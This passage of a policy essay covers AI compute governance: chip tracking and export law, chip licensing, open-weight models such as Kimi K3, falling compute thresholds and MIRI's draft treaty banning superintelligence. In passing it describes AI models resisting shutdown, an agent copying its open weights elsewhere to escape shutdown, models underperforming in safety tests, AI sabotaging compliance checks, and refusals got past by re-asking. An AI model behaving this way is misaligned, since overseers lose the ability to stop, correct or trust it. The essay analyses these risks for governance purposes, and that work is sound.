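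Smuggling adds to the problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives a median estimate that smugglers had moved chips with the combined capacity of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The median is roughly a third of China's computing power and about 3% of the world's, enough for about 230 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at the same time.

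That 3% implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. Even if a registry accounted for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be enough for about 75 simultaneous runs of 10^25, if their holders could bring enough chips together. Such a registry would be a great success by the standards of most regulation, but it could still miss large runs.

Developers can also spread training over several sites. This costs more, but Scher and Thiergart think a state trying to evade a treaty would pay 30% more. Inspectors who monitored only the largest sites would miss such a run, so they would have to examine many smaller ones.

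The last gap matters most for shutdown, because fine-tuning can change how a model talks about its own shutdown and can take very little computing power. 290 chips could finish a 10^21 FLOP fine-tuning run in about two and a half hours, and chip records would not distinguish it from any other short job. Some small models run on a laptop, which no chip registry would cover. Compute monitoring is therefore much better at detecting a new giant model than a change in an existing model's behaviour.

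### Chip law at the end of 2026

The United States has the most developed rules for tracking chips, but lawmakers designed them to keep chips from China, not to find dangerous training runs. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The March 2026 text that Rehman quotes would give the Commerce Department a year to require checks on whether exported chips have reached a forbidden destination. Commerce could choose methods such as audits, company statements and location signals.

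The chip industry publicly opposed the chip-tracking bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm his account. The company already sells a monitoring tool that can show customers which country their chips are in.

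Support for the bill grew in November. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job for 11 days after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed was already under investigation. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Commerce put the company and six others on a trade blacklist on 23 November, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

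Epoch AI describes another large case besides Megaspeed, an indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September. Nvidia says the diversion that authorities and journalists have found is insignificant, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Epoch's figures suggest otherwise, since the publicly alleged cases alone come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

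By early December, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Two related bills would go with it. According to the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), one would give Congress more say over chip exports and the other would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Trump administration commented on the bills in November but did not endorse them.

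A separate rule already covers rented computing power. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, issued it in mid-November to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by using American chips in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

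The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the set amount at the capacity of about 750 H100s, close to the 800 in the table above. That many chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 38 days but would need a little over a year to reach 10^25. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources or work. A registry would need the same provision to deal with training spread over several sites.

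Malaysia is also moving towards a registry. The Vanguard USA reports that the country's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

These measures would help officials outside the United States most. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, so an American company could train an undeclared model in Texas without triggering it. The Act also doesn't cover chips that China makes for itself. A registry meant to find every developer would have to cover domestic chips in both countries.

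### Stopping a run as well as finding it

Location checks would show officials where a chip is but would not let them turn it off. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further and propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines controls in the hardware, a global registry that tracks chips and their users, and laws on exports, production and licences. The hardware could limit how many operations a chip performs, how many other chips it connects to, or how long it runs before a regulator renews its licence. If officials detected a forbidden run, they could refuse the renewal. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this system to taxation, where the law sets the rate, employers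 withhold the money and auditors look for cheats.

How well chip licensing worked would depend heavily on how long each licence lasted. With 30-day licences, a cluster of 2,900 chips could complete about 30% of a run of 10^25 FLOP before it needed a renewal. Refusing the renewal would interrupt training, but waiting for a licence to expire would be much too slow to stop a model that is attacking someone. Shorter licences would stop a model faster, but a fault at the regulator could then shut down hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong.

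Unlike an operator's own switch, chip licences would let the regulator stop a model that had copied itself to somebody else's computers, as long as those computers used licensed chips. Licences would not stop a model running on older or smuggled chips that lacked the control, and a model that resisted shutdown would have a reason to seek them out. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that modify the hardware, are not ready for use.

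### Privacy, cost and false alarms

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location alone doesn't reveal how it is being used. A chip in Singapore could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that a tracking system would give attackers something new to exploit, and that they might be able to fool it.

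The first objection is right, which is why Scher and Thiergart treat location as only the first step. But a location can still prove that a company broke its promise about where the chips would go. Whether the second objection holds depends on the design. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a campaign group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says that the bill forbids backdoors and kill switches. But the sentence it quotes says only that the bill should not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Chip licences would need such a feature, so they would be harder to defend against this objection than a location check.

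The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds to privacy concerns by saying that companies would prove where their chips are, so the government wouldn't track the chips directly. It adds that sites with no internet connection could use audits instead. This approach protects customers but has the same weakness as self-declaration. As a compromise, CSET suggests having an independent body, certified by the government, run the checking system.

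IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Either amount would be small compared with the price of the chips, but following up suspicious results and inspecting thousands of data centres would cost extra.

False alarms could be the more serious problem. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, of which two are breaking the rules, with a test that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. They would expect to flag about 50 honest sites and fewer than two guilty ones. Running a second, independent test of the same quality on the flagged sites would leave two or three honest sites and probably one or two guilty ones, few enough for inspectors to visit. If both tests made the same mistakes, the second would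 help much less.

An alarm should therefore prompt an investigation before anyone makes an accusation. CSET likewise describes location checks as a source of leads. Between rival states, even investigating may cause trouble, because a government that asks to see a military site after a false alarm looks as if it is spying.

Some opponents would reject this monitoring because it gives governments too much power. Barnett and colleagues, who support it, concede that it would significantly expand international authority over AI, but argue that if governments wait until dangerous models have spread, the controls would have to be far more intrusive and might not work. A registry of large chip clusters affects thousands of organisations. Once a dangerous model can run on ordinary computers, officials would have to monitor the owners of those computers too.

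## Released weights and cheaper training

Officials who find a dangerous model may be too late if its developer has already published the weights. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the year's strongest open-weight models (models that anyone can download, run and alter). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, describes a 1.56-terabyte download containing 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter.

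Moonshot's licence lets companies use K3 internally without paying. A company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that this requirement covers almost every cloud platform that resells models, but anyone else with enough chips can run K3 without contacting Moonshot.

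### Who can switch off a downloaded copy

Anyone who downloads the model can run it on their own chips. Moonshot can close its own service, take down the download and end its agreements with hosts, but it has no connection to a copy on somebody else's machine. The holder of each copy can still switch that machine off, so a government that wants the model stopped everywhere has to reach every holder. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point makes the same point about AI in general in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

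If 1,000 people hold copies and each has an independent 99% chance of obeying a shutdown order, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.004%. On average, ten people would keep their copies, and any one of them could publish the model again. An order to Moonshot like the one Anthropic received in June would have left the other hosts running. The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover those hosts either, since each would have to meet the Act's revenue test separately.

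K3's size limits who can run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 20 of them just to hold the weights. But smaller models soon reach the same level of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

Open weights could also make it easier for an agent to escape shutdown. An agent running on K3 could download the model's weights and would need only chips to start a copy of itself elsewhere. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal the weights first.

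### Retraining after the test

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to shutdown, so a certificate covers only the version tested. Anyone with the published weights can make that change. They might do it by accident, for example by rewarding the model only for finished tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with a model's weights can often easily remove its trained refusal of harmful requests. A model's acceptance of shutdown also depends on training, so there is little reason to expect it to be harder to remove. But someone with the weights could instead train the model to shut down more reliably.

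The ShutdownMod results for K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, are therefore weak evidence about altered copies. An inspector could identify a certified version by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the weights. An honest host could use the hash to prove that it was running the certified model, but someone who had altered a private copy would have no reason to show it to an inspector.

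### How far open models trail

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI.

AISI tested AI models' hacking ability in July. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

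Open models are also cheap to run. One attempt at such an attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Other measurements suggest a longer lag. In October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, so a lag measured at four months would really be nearly eight. It concedes that companies hosting open models for private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the lag.

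The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by CAISI and AISI but still trailed the leading American models widely, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 also helped develop attacks without refusing. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of how far open models have recently lagged behind closed ones, though AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the large jumps that two closed models made in April.

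### How a compute threshold ages

The open models' progress also shows how quickly a limit on training compute can become outdated. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for six models. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and the margins of error on the scores are several points wide.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
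| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

On these estimates, GPT-4 exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher, falls below it. New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP excludes even more models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so New York's registry may not cover any Chinese developers.

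Developers keep finding better methods and data, so they need less compute for the same result. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log(10)/log(r) years. The next table applies this to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, or about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. The last column uses the cut-off in MIRI's proposed treaty, which would let groups of up to 16 H100s operate outside monitored buildings.

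| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | H100s needed for 100 days, three years from now | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | About 110 | 4.7 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | About 13 | 2.9 years |
| Sixteenfold | 10 months | 1 | 1.9 years |

The rate at which training compute requirements fall is hard to estimate because it depends on which models one compares. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute 33 months later, which implies a fall of at least 1.8-fold a year, since the newer model is also far more capable. DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with about an eighth of the compute. Over a year, that pace would mean a fall of about four thousandfold, which is too fast to be a plausible trend. The gap in compute between those two models must come mostly from how the two companies train their models.

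A comparison within one company avoids some of this problem. Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek gained about four points with almost the same compute. The direction fits the claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that capability at a fixed amount of compute rises rapidly, but a gain that small could be partly noise. None of these comparisons can settle whether the rate is closer to threefold or sixteenfold, and it may not stay constant. A regulator would be wise to plan for the faster rates and set a lower threshold, which it can raise later, because a threshold that is too high would miss dangerous models.

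### What the operation count leaves out

Even at a single point in time, training compute is only a rough guide to capability. Grok 4 scored about the same as Kimi K2.5, though it used nearly 90 times as much compute if Epoch AI's speculative figure is right.

Training takes less compute partly because of a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's weights for each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. Training compute grows with the number in use, so this model needs roughly a tenth of the operations an ordinary model of the same size would need for the same text. ChinaTalk argues that counting operations makes such models look weaker than they are.

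A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is known as distillation. The new model benefits from the stronger one's training, but the compute for that training doesn't count towards the new model's total. Any model may also do better if its operator lets it work longer on each task, which increases the compute used for inference but not for training.

### Keeping the limit useful

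Regulators could lower the threshold regularly. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP has to drop to about 2.8 × 10^23 after two years to cover the same capability. About 80 H100s could reach that in 100 days, so the rule would start to affect universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues would already require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, which three H100s could reach in the same period. They would also restrict research into more efficient training.

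China has proposed measuring capability more directly. A draft of 16 October 2026 would require an export licence for the weights of any model that reaches 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or the global top ten on various public measures. K3 exceeds the parameter limit, though a developer could design its next model to stay just below it. The top-ten criterion doesn't become outdated as training gets cheaper, but a model that was still dangerous would drop off the list once ten better ones appeared.

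### Rules on release

Officials have to apply a rule on open weights before a developer publishes them, whatever the threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which a developer may release a model more openly only if a rigorous assessment supports doing so. Assessors should try retraining the model to resist shutdown, since someone else could do so after its release.

China's commerce ministry says its draft AI export curbs would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, and the government promises simpler procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law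 firm JT&N, says the licence requirement for such exports was still a draft in mid-November, but a temporary rule already required exporters to register them in advance.

The United States has not restricted Chinese open-weight models. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of these models. The aim was to discourage use, but the disclosures would also give officials a partial list of companies to contact if one of the models had to be switched off.

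Governments could also regulate cloud companies, because most people who want to run K3 will have to rent chips. The rules could require these companies to check who is renting and to shut down a named model on request. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Moonshot's licence may have accidentally created one. Interconnected explains that an American host with a contract is clearly doing business with Moonshot, which sanctions could forbid, whereas courts might treat a plain download as an exempt transfer of information. Screening would miss hosts in countries that don't cooperate and people who own their chips. It would also need a much lower cut-off than America's November rule on rented chips, which starts at about 750 H100s, because about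 20 can hold K3.

### The case for publishing weights

Restricting release would also sacrifice some benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, which some safety research requires, and AISI relies on this access. Researchers can also repeat a shutdown test on the same model years later, which may not be possible with a closed model because its developer can change or withdraw it.

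Open weights also spread power. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that they protect organisations from being locked into a single provider. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, the letter gained 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has nevertheless joined Nvidia in opposing such bans. The June order against Fable 5 gives the letter's argument some force, because customers running their own copies could have kept working, but they could also keep running a model after a justified order.

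The letter concedes that developers lose control of released weights, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted there replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can. Epoch AI's work on the Firefox browser supports the critic, since GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders could leave attackers less time to exploit such fixes by delivering them sooner, and they have some time to prepare in the months before open models catch up.

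The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests a compromise in which American laboratories regularly release capable open models after independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law. Models that pass would still offer many of the benefits of open release. The proposal assumes that evaluators can recognise a model that is unsafe to release, and they could not undo a mistake after release.

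### How long large developers are the only ones that matter

Suppose a closed developer first reaches a dangerous capability with a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the law covers every training run above 10^25. If open models keep improving at their recent pace and nobody restricts their release, a comparable model could be public in four to eight months. The law would then no longer cover everyone able to use such a model.

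If governments did prevent the release, a developer below the threshold could train its own version after about ten months at the sixteenfold rate, or 2.1 years at the threefold rate. Officials could gain more time by lowering the threshold as training required less compute. This would work until 16 H100s were enough to train the model, which would take between 2.7 and 6.8 years. These figures assume that the developer starts from scratch. One that builds on a published model could finish sooner.

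A rule aimed at large developers can therefore cover every capable developer for perhaps half a year if weight releases are not controlled, and for a few years if they are. Moonshot and its Chinese competitors are also large developers, so the rule could apply to them before they publish their weights, but only if Beijing enforces it.

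## A treaty and a US bill to ban superintelligence

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. That November, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement to impose such a ban worldwide, which the United States and China would lead jointly. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law banning superintelligence.

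The agreement would stop anyone from building superintelligence until the dangers were under control, which its authors think could take decades. They argue that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

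### What developers could still train

Under the draft, a developer could train freely up to 10^22 FLOP, would need permission between 10^22 and 10^24, and couldn't train at all above 10^24. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach the lower limit, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident.

To get permission, the developer would have to open all its training code and data to inspectors before starting. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods from an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if they saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

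By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were open-weight. Scher and colleagues thought it impractical to stop people from using these models, so anyone would be allowed to keep running them, but nobody would be allowed to retrain one with more than 10^23 FLOP. That limit is far too high to prevent small changes. A fine-tuning run of 10^21 FLOP may be enough to change how a model responds to shutdown, and it wouldn't need permission.

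Any cluster of chips with more capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

The memory limit would also help officials find and stop released models. Kimi K3's weights fill the memory of at least 20 H100s, so unless its hosts compressed the model, they would have to run it in a declared building, where officials could find it.

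The draft acknowledges that holding AI at its present level would mean giving up some benefits. Existing models would stay in use, researchers could still build specialised systems for tasks such as drug discovery, and officials could exempt larger training runs for medicine or self-driving cars. But people would lose any benefits from better general-purpose models. That loss seems worth accepting if the chance of extinction is 10%, but a halt lasting decades would be much harder to justify if the chance is one in 10,000.

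### Why the draft restricts research

The draft must also account for the steady fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, but they worry more about sudden drops. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If the compute needed kept falling, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

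The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more powerful or efficient AI chips. Officials would allow some of this research under supervision and forbid the rest. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing forbidden research.

The restriction on research is probably the hardest part of the agreement to accept. A lecturer might have to ask an official whether next week's class was legal, and the answer could change as the field developed. The paper admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that AI improves through both computing power and better methods, so a ban that covered only one would eventually fail.

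### Why it doesn't ban shutdown resistance

None of the draft's fifteen articles forbids building a model that resists shutdown. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict models according to their abilities. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, let alone whether it will resist shutdown. If officials waited to test the finished model, they might have to control everyone who runs it, not just the few organisations that can train it.

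Counting operations avoids much of the testing problem while the halt lasts. Inspectors don't need to know a model's goals, and a model can't pass by behaving differently during the inspection. But officials would still have to test models trained with permission to decide whether 10^24 FLOP was still a safe limit. If a model performed below its ability in those tests, they could leave the limit too high. To end the halt, they would have to decide, without having a superintelligence to test, that developers could keep one under human control.

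The draft also leaves today's models running, including any that resist shutdown. In August 2025 its authors thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to help build superintelligence. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company, and Amodei has warned that developers are using AI to build better AI faster. By the authors' reasoning, an agreement signed now might have to restrict what existing models do as well as the training of new ones.

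### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body under a director-general would keep the register, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

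Other countries could suggest changes, but the council could adopt an amendment without their consent. A French developer might have to show its training code to American and Chinese inspectors under rules France had no vote on. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence with little public oversight. That is a good reason to have some agreement, but it doesn't justify having only two countries run it. Under the draft, the council could add members, though each new member would also have a veto.

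Under the proposal, the United States and China would build up to the agreement in stages. They would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems each year, and warn each other of large training runs. They would adopt the limits only after testing ways to check compliance. Each early step would be useful even if the later ones never happened, but developers could keep training larger models throughout the negotiations.

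### From a tip-off to an inspection

Suppose a company hides 600 H100s in a warehouse, in a country that has signed the agreement but isn't on the council. Each chip can perform about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day, so the company would reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP after 48 days. On day 20 an engineer reports the project through the technical body's confidential channel. Officials compare sales records with the country's register and find that 600 chips are missing.

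The United States complains to the country's government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. On day 25 the government replies that the chips are in storage. The United States asks for a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Both council members must approve it. The draft sets no deadline for their decision, so suppose they take two days. The country must then admit inspectors within 24 hours, while officials watch the site and search anyone leaving.

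The inspectors arrive on day 28, when the run is nearly 60% complete. The country has to stop the run, and the council can demand extra monitoring, make the country give up the chips or call for sanctions. If the country refuses to let the inspectors in, other governments can restrict its trade, freeze assets, ban its officials from travelling and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would allow any member with credible evidence to sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the site.

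Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. With that many, the company would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than six days, so the run could be over almost as soon as the government had to answer the first complaint. But the draft's limit is deliberately low, and a run of 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would take about 19 months. Inspectors who needed a week or two could therefore usually prevent the largest violations.

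The procedure is much weaker if the warehouse is in China or the United States. Both council members must agree to an inspection and to a finding that somebody broke the rules, so the suspected government could block either. The other government would have to rely on its own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum. If it became convinced its rival was cheating, it could tolerate the project or act against a nuclear-armed state.

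The drafters could reduce this problem by letting either government demand an inspection without the other's approval. Each would then have to admit its main rival to some of its most secret sites, perhaps up to 20 times a year, the draft's limit for each country.

### Countries that stay out

The draft treaty would put countries that don't join at a disadvantage. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but would normally refuse to sell chips or the machines that make them to non-members. A non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member country. The sales restrictions would work well against a country that imports all its chips, but much less well against one that can make its own.

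A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. For example, the two countries could each install a switch in the other's data centres that would shut the chips down permanently. Either government could then enforce the agreement without bombing the other country, but each would also be giving its rival a way to cripple part of its economy.

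The most serious objection is that enforcement could start a war. The treaty's proponents argue that force must be available because some leaders may wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. The draft treaty limits attacks to what is necessary and proportionate. It requires the attacker to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it forbids attempts to take territory or change a government. Members also promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

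Countries that never joined have made no such promise. A government that doubts the danger from superintelligence would see a strike on its data centre as an act of war. The draft justifies pre-emptive strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to self-defence after an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether and when it allows a state to strike first.

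The evidence may also be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous superintelligence, and bombing it has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. Bombing the project would then probably be more dangerous than leaving it alone. Force makes sense under this agreement only if the attacker has good reason to think the project is real and close to success.

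### How officials could find forbidden research

Research is easier to hide than a large training run. Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft would let anyone keep twice that many chips outside monitored buildings.

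Small experiments can take a secret project only so far, though, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. Researchers need more chips to find out which ideas are worth pursuing. Scher proposes that inspectors look for unfamiliar methods in the code of training runs on declared chips. A secret laboratory could still invent a better method, but using it in a monitored data centre would risk exposure.

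The paper lists 28 ways to detect or prevent forbidden research. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem the most promising against secret projects. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme for AI could offer asylum to informants and their families. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, so officials could interview a large share of them.

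Companies that used to develop frontier models would come under closer supervision. Outside auditors could work there full-time, and software could check the companies' code and report violations without revealing trade secrets. AI systems would do much of that checking, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody had tricked the AI and that it wasn't sabotaging the checks.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. The compute needed for a given capability usually falls threefold each year, so a tenfold reduction takes about 2.1 years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same reduction would take about 21 years with 10% of the effort remaining. The slowdown would probably be smaller, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas.

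That estimate could also be wrong if AI systems learn to do the research themselves. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, any of whom might report it, but with capable enough AI it would need only chips and a copy of the model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. Some of the proposed methods, such as monitoring researchers' computers, could also help a government suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

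### When the halt would end

The draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might relax it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and perhaps a single, internationally monitored development project.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looks more closely at how an agreement might end by comparing possible conditions for raising a limit on training compute. In the table, accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safer to develop.

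| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom left to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition; all members must consent | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events lead a state to withdraw | Low | Low | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global development project exists | Medium | High | Low |
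| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium |

The most accurate condition is also the hardest to define. Governments could ask a council of experts but might disagree with its judgement about which risks matter most. They could instead require developers to pass a difficult test. In an example Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful questions, and none got all ten answers. When the developer let the public try, several people got all ten within five days. An agreement that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too early.

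Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions. Members would have to accept its proposals. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Under MIRI's draft, one council member could keep the limits in place forever, even after superintelligence had become safe to build. Finke's plan instead gives the advantage to states that want to race, because such a state could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Companies could also spend the agreement's last year preparing large data centres. As expiry approached, members would have less future cooperation to lose by cheating, as in the repeated games that Abraham and colleagues describe.

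The plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly bought enough chips to catch up, members would need to be free to respond before it finished building. But if a member left in order to race, the others would also have only four months to react.

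### A halt or a supervised slowdown

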